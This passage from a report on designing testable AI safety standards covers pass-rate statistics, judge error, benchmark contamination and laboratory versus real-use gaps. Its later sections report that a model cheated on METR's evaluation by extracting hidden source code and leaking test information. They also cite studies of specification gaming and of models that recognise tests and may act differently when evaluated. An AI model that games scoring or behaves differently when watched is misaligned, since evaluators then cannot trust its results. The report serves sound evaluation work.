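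They propose putting standards for individual domains beneath the general ones, with a repository of recommended tests that standards bodies maintain and providers can contribute to. The repository could be updated faster than a standard, but it would also give providers a new way to pick favourable tests, since they could try several and report the one with the best result. Requiring providers to name the test and the limit before running anything would prevent much of this.

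Both papers accept that context matters, but they disagree about who should turn "appropriate" into a number. A standards committee has a weak mandate to decide how many cancers software may miss, but a provider has an even weaker one, as well as a financial interest in the answer. The division of labour in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* seems the most workable. The general standard would define families of tests, and a profile for each sector would set the limits. A profile for clinical software, for example, could set the minimum shares of sick patients the software must detect and of healthy patients it must clear, for stated rates of the disease. A profile for railways could use the same families of tests with different limits.

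Until the profiles exist, a standard could specify the measurement without setting a limit. If every provider of a melanoma tool had to report its recall and precision on data collected in the same way, an outsider could check the published figures and compare tools. No tool could pass or fail, but the provider's claim would be specific enough to be proved wrong.

### What the international standards cover

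When companies advertise a certificate for an AI standard, the standard is most likely ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not its products, and only within a scope the organisation declares. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditing bodies. Portail Qualité lists both standards as published.

The scope matters to anyone reading the certificate because a company might certify the department that builds its customer-service assistant and leave out the one that builds its recruitment software. Forster and colleagues note that the standard can support a company's governance but does not remove the AI Act's obligations on the product.

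CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act, with an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. The October 2025 draft defines quality as meeting the Act's regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition ties the management system more closely to the law, but most of the standard's requirements are still about what a provider plans, documents and reviews.

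The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers AI testing, so it sounds closer to a conformance suite. Portail Qualité listed the series as still under development in July 2026. Some of its parts are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is too unsettled for a full international standard. The overview part adapts the general software-testing standards in the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI. It helps testers plan tests according to risk, choose techniques and record what they did.

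These are the procedures that Gray and colleagues wanted alongside every test tool. They would help a laboratory, but they don't specify which prompts to send or how many bad answers to allow. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find that older standards on software testing and machine learning also give more guidance on procedure than on acceptable performance. One document in the 29119 series calls for testers to justify their metrics in terms of the system's risks, but leaves the choice of metrics to them. Two laboratories could follow such guidance, test the same assistant with different prompts and limits, and reach opposite verdicts.

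Other international projects come closer to specifying how to measure a system. Portail Qualité lists work on performance measures for classification and recommendation systems, and on evaluation methods for software that processes language. Standards like these could ensure that two laboratories mean the same thing by "recall". A sector profile could then cite them and add a limit, as a steel contract can cite a standard method of measuring strength.

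### China's pass rates

Unlike the EU, China has put numbers in its requirements. Its national standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The figures below come from TC260-003, so anyone testing a service today should take the current ones from the national standard.

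TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. The provider has to build three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
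| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third bank prevents a service from passing by refusing everything, which was also the problem with the server and the privacy assistant. The pairing is good test design, and committees elsewhere could copy it even if they rejected every item on China's list of prohibited content.

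The numbers make a verdict possible, but they leave much undefined. The provider writes the questions, so one company could fill its bank with blunt requests and another with carefully disguised ones. Both would face the same 95% threshold on tests of very different difficulty. The provider may also do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and raters can disagree about whether a borderline answer is acceptable.

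An overall pass rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the more serious risks. If a bank of 2,000 has 50 on one of them, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25. A service could answer all 25 badly and still score 97.5% by answering the rest well. A separate minimum pass rate for each risk would prevent this, though it would need more questions.

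European drafts let the provider choose the limit, while the Chinese document sets the limit but lets the provider choose the questions. With either choice, a provider can get a weak system to pass. An outsider can compare two services only if both are tested with the same questions, judge and limit.

### AILuminate and tests without a standard

MLCommons came closer to this with AILuminate, the successor to its proof-of-concept benchmark, although no standards body had asked for it. The first full version, released in December 2024, covers 12 hazard categories in conversations with general-purpose chatbots, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified specialist advice. Written guidelines for each category explain which answers count as violations.

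The English version has about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on roughly half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official tests so that developers can't train their systems on them. A group of AI models judges the responses. All systems therefore get the same hidden prompts and the same judges, which the Chinese document does not guarantee.

AILuminate grades a system on a five-step scale, mostly by comparing it with a reference system built from openly available models. A system gets "Good" if its rate of violating answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, and "Very Good" if it is below 0.5 times. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1% violating answers. For example, if the reference system gave violating answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that did so for 2.5%, or 300 out of 12,000 prompts, would be "Good".

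"Good" means about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a school or a hospital, but a buyer might easily assume it is. A relative scale also makes the grades hard to use in a standard, because a product's grade could change when the reference system changes, even if the product stays the same. The "Excellent" grade uses a fixed rate instead, so it would be easier to turn into a requirement.

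The 2024 version judges one answer to one prompt at a time, so it can't detect an assistant that refuses a request nine times and complies on the tenth. It also doesn't test agents that send emails or change files.

AILuminate shows that people can write detailed safety tests before a formal standard exists. A committee could start from the benchmark's hazard definitions and practice prompts, check where experts disagree with the judges, and write its requirements to match what the tests can detect. It would still need to add a requirement such as "the system shall give violating answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts in each category".

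A committee that starts from the AILuminate benchmark may concentrate on its 12 categories because tests for them are ready, and neglect hazards that nobody has turned into prompts. The committee should therefore list its own hazards first and then check which ones the benchmark covers.

### Which requirements could have tests now

The table sorts some common subjects of AI safety standards by how ready they are for testing. The judgements are rough, because a committee's wording could make most of these subjects easier or harder to test.

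| Subject | Could tests start now? | What the standard must define |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Yes | The events to record and the fields for each |
| Identifying the version | Yes | An identifier that testers can read from the system |
| Stopping or overriding the system | Yes | A time limit and the actions that must stop |
| Refusing specified harmful requests | Yes, with provisional limits | Violating answers, attack strength and a separate limit for each hazard |
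| Accuracy at one defined task | Yes, sector by sector | The metric, representative data and a limit |
| Robustness to named changes in the input | Yes | The changes and the tolerable loss of performance |
| Resistance to prompt injection | In part | The attacker's knowledge, time and number of attempts |
| Effective human oversight | Not yet | A measure of whether people notice and correct errors |
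| Harm by agents over long tasks | Not yet | Realistic situations and a way to judge long records of actions |
| Acceptable overall risk, including to fundamental rights | No | An agreed way to combine very different harms |

The first three subjects resemble ordinary software requirements, so a committee would have little excuse for publishing them without tests. They also matter for safety, because investigators depend on the log after an accident, and a stop button that leaves an agent's last ten commands running is dangerous. An outsider could run most of these tests with an account on the system and access to its log.

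Human oversight shows why some subjects belong in more than one row. A tester can confirm within minutes that an operator is able to reject a recommendation to deny someone a loan. Whether operators actually reject incorrect recommendations depends on their training, workload and trust in the software. Testing this would take an experiment with people doing the real job, and there is no agreed design for one. A standard whose tests covered only the ability to reject recommendations could give the impression that the oversight works.

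Auditors and regulators will probably always have to judge the last row. A committee can require a provider to explain how it weighed a small chance of injury against a larger chance of unfair treatment, but it can't supply an expected result for that decision. Broad words such as "appropriate" are most defensible here, because a falsely precise number would only hide the judgement.

Europe's best opportunity to write tests alongside a standard is probably the accuracy part that Germany's standards body started work on in August 2026. The text is still easy to change, and there are just under 16 months before the first high-risk obligations apply. JTC 21 could pick two or three well-understood tasks, such as reading one type of medical image, and have testers try each draft clause on existing products. For the drafts that went out to enquiry in May, the same work may have to wait for a second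 edition.

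## How many tests a pass or fail needs when outputs vary

If a standard allows an assistant to disclose another customer's data in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, the laboratory has to work out how many conversations to run. Ordinary software rarely raises this problem. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state, so one run per test is enough. A server that answers a malformed message with error code 12 today will do so tomorrow if nothing has changed.

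A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so an assistant might refuse a request for data ten times and disclose the data on the eleventh. If it discloses the data in 2% of runs of a given conversation, a single run will miss the fault 98% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but outputs can vary even when it is set to zero. One cause is how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators.

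Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested a model on a set of risky prompts, sending each one 100 times. About 5.5% of responses were safety failures at temperature 0, and about 7.6% at temperature 1. These are averages across prompts, so they don't show how many prompts failed every time and how many failed only occasionally. A test that runs each prompt once can't distinguish these two kinds of prompt either.

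### A failure rate needs a population

A claim about such a system has to be about how often it fails, which depends on the situations it faces. Datla and colleagues found failure rates of 2% for plain prompts and 58% for obfuscated ones. At those rates, an assistant would fail about 7.6% of the time if one prompt in ten were obfuscated, and 30% of the time if half were. A standard that limits the failure rate therefore also has to specify the mix of prompts.

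NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions might have been harder, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

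Customers care about the second kind of claim, since their conversations won't be in the test. To support it, the laboratory needs a written description of the population and a way to sample it at random. For the customer-data rule, an annex could list the share of each request type, wording style and conversation length, and a program could generate conversations in those proportions. If a committee instead writes 200 scenarios by hand, the results apply to those 200, and applying them more widely is a matter of judgement.

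### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the assistant discloses data with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The probability of no disclosures in n conversations is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 100 conversations would contain no disclosures about 37% of the time, so finding none in 100 would be weak evidence that p is below 1%.

By convention, testers often want this probability to be at most 5%:

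(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If all n conversations are clean, the laboratory can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, provided that n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, this minimum is close to 3/p. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean conversations, and the 0.1% limit in the customer-data rule requires 2,995. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983.

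The number of conversations needed grows tenfold each time the limit falls tenfold. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works for a security company's research laboratory, calculates that a limit of 0.01% needs 29,956 conversations and one of 0.001% needs 299,572. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a limit of 1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts. A clean result therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, but not a lower limit, even if the prompts are independent.

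The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the systems that pass are below the limit. Suppose 100 developers submit assistants, 90 with a true rate of 0.1% and ten with a true rate of 0.01%. On average, between four and five of the 90 would pass and between seven and eight of the ten would, so more than a third of the passes would go to assistants that don't meet the requirement.

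### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when a test passes a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit, and a false fail occurs when it fails a system whose rate is below the limit. The zero-failure rule controls only false passes. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a probability of 0.9995^2995, or about 22%, of completing 2,995 conversations without a disclosure. The test would therefore fail it almost four times out of five even though it meets the requirement. To have a 90% chance of passing, an assistant would need a true rate of about 0.0035%, nearly 30 times lower than the limit.

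The laboratory can reduce false fails by allowing some disclosures and running more conversations. With one disclosure allowed, the probability of passing is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), where the second term is the probability of exactly one failure. This falls to 5% at p = 0.1% when n is about 4,740. The same calculation works for larger allowances. Each plan in this table gives an assistant at exactly 0.1% a 5% chance of passing:

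| Disclosures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

A plan that allows ten disclosures in 16,960 conversations requires an observed rate of about 0.06% or less, well below the 0.1% limit. A more lenient rule, which many people would write first, is to pass any system whose observed rate is no higher than the limit. With 3,000 conversations, this rule allows three disclosures. It would pass an assistant whose true rate is exactly 0.1% about 65% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.2% about 15% of the time. China's pass rates for generative AI services also apply to the observed share of answers.

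Since all four plans carry the same risk of a false pass at the limit, a standard could let the developer choose among them. A developer confident of a very low rate would pick the short test, and one closer to the limit could choose the long one. The developer would have to choose before the first conversation. If the laboratory planned 2,995 conversations but could switch to the second plan after seeing one disclosure, and continue to about 4,740, an assistant at the limit would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it would have two ways to pass.

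Retakes are a bigger problem because an assistant at the limit that fails can take a fresh test of the same size, and after 14 attempts it's more likely than not to have passed at least once. The standard therefore needs rules on how many attempts a developer gets and whether the developer must publish the failed ones.

### Conversations that resemble one another

These figures assume independent conversations, and test writers often break this assumption to save work. They may write 300 scenarios and have a model paraphrase each one ten times. If an assistant handles the first paraphrase safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so those nine add less information than nine new scenarios would.

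Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if conversations from one scenario are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. With m conversations per scenario, the variance of the measured rate is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten paraphrases and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 2,995 conversations carry roughly the information of 2,995 / 5.5, or about 545, independent ones. By this calculation, a clean result would support a claim of "below 0.55%", not "below 0.1%".

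Kaur warns that the division is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect describes the spread of an average, while a zero-failure test depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a model such as the beta-binomial, in which the failure rate varies from scenario to scenario. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model shows only that the failure rate in the example is below 0.34%, which is lower than the rule of thumb gives but still more than three times the limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 10,200 conversations with ten paraphrases per scenario, or 2,995 if each conversation had its own scenario.

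The correlation varies too much for a committee to guess it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 in GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each school mathematics problem, and about 0.04 for tasks from the same project in SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

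A small pilot can be enough to estimate the correlation. Qiu estimated it from 15 of the original mathematics questions and predicted that concentrating the test on ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured figure on other questions was 3.52. But these were scores on tasks that models often fail. A pilot for the customer-data rule might contain no disclosures, which would leave no data for estimating a correlation. For rare failures, it seems safer to run one conversation per scenario, even though this requires writing more scenarios.

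Repeating a conversation creates the same dependence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing evaluations, cites earlier work in which accounting for repeated runs made standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones. Repeats still show how often a particular scenario fails, which helps a developer trying to fix the failure. NIST recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question.

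The standard also has to define what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of responses that were harmful is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that produced a harmful response.

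### When the judge is wrong

A model that judges the conversations adds errors of its own. If it wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, it will produce about 30 false failures in 2,995 of them. Even a perfect assistant would almost certainly fail a test that allows no failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for such errors with a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. The sample gives two numbers: the share a of good answers that the judge wrongly flags, and the share s of real failures that it catches. If the judge flags a share f of the test conversations, their formula, rewritten for failures, is:

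true failure rate = (f − a)/(s − a)

Suppose the judge flags 36 of 2,995 conversations, or 1.2%, and the labelled sample puts a at 1% and s at 90%. The corrected failure rate is about 0.23%. But a is an estimate. If it came from 1,000 good answers, ten of which the judge flagged, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.8%, before allowing for chance in the test itself.

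Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of that width is useful for a model that fails a third of the time, but it is far too wide for checking a failure limit of 0.1%.

For rare failures, it is better to have people read every conversation the judge flags. Thirty transcripts are a day's work at most, and careful readers would remove most of the false failures. They would not find the disclosures the judge misses, so the laboratory needs more clean conversations to make up for them. If the judge catches 90% of disclosures, the laboratory needs 3,328 clean conversations instead of 2,995, and if it catches only half, 5,990. The laboratory can estimate the catch rate by planting disclosures in transcripts. If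 the judge finds all 29 planted disclosures, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it catches more than 90% of disclosures of that kind.

Human labels contain mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a laboratory that treats them as the truth measures how often the judge agrees with the annotators, not how often the judge is right. Planted order numbers avoid this problem because the laboratory knows the correct answer.

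### Attackers who search for failures

Random sampling supports a claim only about the population the laboratory sampled. Kaur illustrates this with separate distributions for test inputs and real use. If failures occur in situations that are rare in the test and common in use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

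An attacker can raise the failure rate by choosing inputs deliberately. Suppose an assistant discloses data only when a request contains an unusual phrase that appears in one conversation in 10,000. It would pass the 2,995-conversation test about 74% of the time, and the claim that its failure rate is below 0.1% would be true. But anyone who found the phrase could use it to cause a disclosure in every conversation.

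A standard can include claims about attackers if it counts attack campaigns instead of conversations. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last, has run only one trial because the attempts depend on one another. A second trial must start over with a different person or a fresh random seed, and no shared notes. To claim that fewer than 1% of such campaigns succeed, a laboratory would need to run 299 campaigns and have all of them fail, which would take 299 days of expert work if each took a day. The claim would still cover only attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

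Fewer campaigns can be informative if they reliably distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. A laboratory could measure the 90% by attacking a model known to have the weakness, though Kaur says developers almost never report this. The 10% is harder to measure because the laboratory would need a model it already knew was acceptable.

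### Fixing the system under test

A failure rate applies only to the system configuration that was tested. Changing the test harness alone can greatly change the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the Standard and Provider Adapter scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at "none" they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

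Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to show what a model can do with its provider's features. It now reports both with clear labels, but confusion arose when people dropped the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

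Puzzle scores don't show how much a harness would affect safety, or in which direction. A harness that preserves more of a conversation could help an assistant remember which customer it is serving, or could give it more of another customer's data to leak. A conformance test should therefore use the harness that customers will get. Testing products with the same harness would still be useful for comparing them, but those results would need a separate label.

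NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network builds on that draft and tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the prompt templates, and whether safeguards are on. The serving company matters because one provider may run a compressed version of a model or allow shorter conversations, which can make it a materially different product under the same name. Both guides are voluntary. The Network's guide also doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or tests of how a model tends to behave, so a safety committee would have to adapt it.

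For the customer-data rule, the record would also need to include the standing instructions, the lookup tool and the database permissions, since the leaks in the retail experiment came partly from the lookup tool.

### What the standard must fix in advance

Developers' published results rarely allow calculations like these. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials, and no information on how much the trials depended on one another. A standard could require all of this, with the following choices written down before testing starts:

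| What to fix | Example for the customer-data rule |
|---|---|
| Limit and confidence | Below 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Population | Conversations generated from the annex, in stated proportions |
| Trial | One conversation of up to 20 turns |
| Plan | 2,995 conversations with no disclosures, or about 4,740 with at most one |
| Dependence | One conversation per scenario |
| Judging | A named judge version, human review of every flag, and a minimum catch rate on planted disclosures |
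| Invalid runs | Repeat a conversation only if the network or harness fails, and report how many |
| Attempts | One per version, with every result published |
| Attackers | A separate limit for campaigns, with their skill, time and tools |
| System under test | Model version, serving company, standing instructions, tools, data permissions, filters, sampling settings and harness |

The standard should specify the limit, the confidence level and the population, while the developer can supply the details of its system and choose among the approved plans. If the laboratory registers the completed, dated table before the first run, as researchers do when they preregister a study, an outsider can check that nobody changed the plan after seeing the results.

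## What happens when developers know the tests in advance

Registering the plan keeps a laboratory honest, but it doesn't stop a developer from preparing for the tests. A published suite gives every developer the same target and lets anyone repeat a test whose result looks wrong. Publication also lets a developer fit a product to the tests, so that it passes them without meeting the standard in other situations.

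How much this matters depends on how many behaviours the standard covers. Suppose the suite for the server rule tests every way a message can be malformed. A programmer who reads the tests and fixes the server until it passes has more or less implemented the rule. The programmer could write code that recognises only the exact test messages, but a general check for a missing length field is no harder to write.

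But a developer could train an assistant on all 2,995 conversations in a suite until it disclosed nothing in any of them, and it might still disclose an address when a customer worded the request differently. Nobody could tell by reading the model, as they could by reading the server's code, whether it had learned the rule or only the examples.

### Test items in the training data

AI developers train their models on text from the web, so a public suite can end up in the training data even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened to a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a fault and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

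OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

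A test like that is faulty because it rejects correct work. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. It did not audit the rest. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description didn't give, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't mention. Three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set.

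Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test rejects correct fixes, a model that has never seen the task can write one and still fail, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. A conformance suite with both problems would fail conforming products and pass products trained on the answers.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced software engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

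OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it has a reason to care when a test rejects its models' work. Both benchmarks test coding, so the audits don't show how common such faults are in safety tests. But there is little reason to expect fewer, because a coding test can run the program, while many safety tests need a judge to interpret a conversation.

### Exploiting the scoring

A model can also score well by exploiting a weakness it finds during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own change records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

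In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On some tasks, the model cheated instead of doing the work. In one, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

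The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but that still depends on detecting them.

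More careful reasoning doesn't seem to prevent this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak tendency for models to exploit the scoring more often at higher reasoning effort, with large differences between models.

An agent taking the privacy test might find the laboratory's list of planted order numbers and withhold those numbers but no others. A standard therefore needs a rule, written before the first run, that defines an exploit and sets the verdict for one. For a safety test, a fail seems right, because an operator would want to know that the agent had broken into the scoring. The developer should also get the log, in case the harness left the answers where an ordinary search would find them.

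### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes detect that a conversation is a test even if no developer has seen it. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters if the model then behaves differently. For example, an assistant might learn that two customers with the same name and zip code usually mean a privacy test, and take more care than it would with real customers.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI ran experiments that added remarks about being evaluated to a model's written reasoning, or removed them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how often models took covert actions. But similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models that anyone can download, and other researchers found that the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

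There is better evidence that models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real transcripts. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Asking the question may help the models, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a developer's actual traffic.

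Keeping tests secret does little to stop models from recognising them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own test runs and real conversations. In every group of tests, including two private sets that OpenAI uses internally, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs as evaluations. It gave that label to only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

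A laboratory can't rely on the model to mention its suspicion either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six downloadable models. Each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model spoke of being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

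More realistic tests can help. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated AI laboratory in which models worked as research assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that models performed close to chance when asked to distinguish runs of ordinary tasks in this setting from the Institute's real use of a coding assistant. The Institute tested only a few scenarios, and making a whole suite this realistic would be expensive.

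### Laboratory and road emissions

Car emissions show what can happen over a longer period when an industry knows the test conditions. Official carbon dioxide (CO₂) values come from a standard laboratory test, so manufacturers know the speeds, temperatures and settings in advance. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), by the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared these values with road data from about 1.3 million cars in eight European countries. On average, new cars' emissions on the road exceeded the official values by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes the organisation's estimate that less than half of the official reductions since 2001 had occurred on the road.

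One cause was the "road load", the figures used to set how much air and rolling resistance the laboratory equipment simulates. ICCT (2015) listed it among four main reasons for unrealistic values. If a manufacturer measures resistance on a car with ideal tyres on an ideal track, its official value falls although the cars it sells are no cleaner.

Europe then replaced the test cycle with one designed to be closer to real driving. The ICCT put the gap at 8% in 2018. The cars can't have changed that much in a year, so the gap presumably shrank because the new test gave higher official values. By 2022 the gap was 14%, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024). The European Commission, using different data, found gaps of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars registered in 2021. It agrees that the new cycle narrowed the gap, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around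 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The better test made the official values more accurate, but manufacturers apparently began adapting to it too.

Some of the gap between official and real emissions comes from wrong assumptions about how people use their cars, rather than from fitting cars to the test. An ICCT study described by newmobility.news (2026) found that plug-in hybrids emit about five times their official values on average. A hybrid whose owner rarely charges it runs mostly on petrol, so the official value will be too low if the test assumes more charging than people do. An AI standard would make the same mistake if one in 100 requests in its annex were obfuscated, but real customers obfuscated one in ten.

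### Secret items and public practice sets

The most direct remedy for contamination is to hold some items back, as AILuminate does with about half of its prompts. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks for its own evaluations, though it calls the approach resource-intensive. The items also have to stay private during testing. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every prompt the laboratory sends, so the laboratory needs either an enforceable agreement that the developer won't keep the prompts or a copy of the system to run itself.

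Keeping tests secret also hides mistakes in them. OpenAI's reviewers could find faults in the coding tests because they could read them, and even then the first audit took at least six engineers per task. Under SEP-2484, an implementer disputes a test by citing the specification, but a developer can't do that for a conversation it has never seen. The laboratory could show the developer each failed conversation and then retire it, but it would have to write a replacement every time.

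A public practice set makes up for some of this. Developers can use it to learn the format and challenge the scoring before a result counts. The few draft tests that a committee writes early can become the first items in the set. Developers will also train on the set, so a good practice score means little by itself.

The difference between the two scores can reveal this training if both sets are random samples from the same population. Suppose an assistant makes no disclosures in 3,000 practice conversations and 12 in 3,000 secret ones. If it were equally likely to fail in either set, the chance that all 12 disclosures would fall in the secret set would be 1 in 4,096. The developer has therefore almost certainly fitted the assistant to the practice set, which makes the secret result more reliable.

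### New items from a fixed specification

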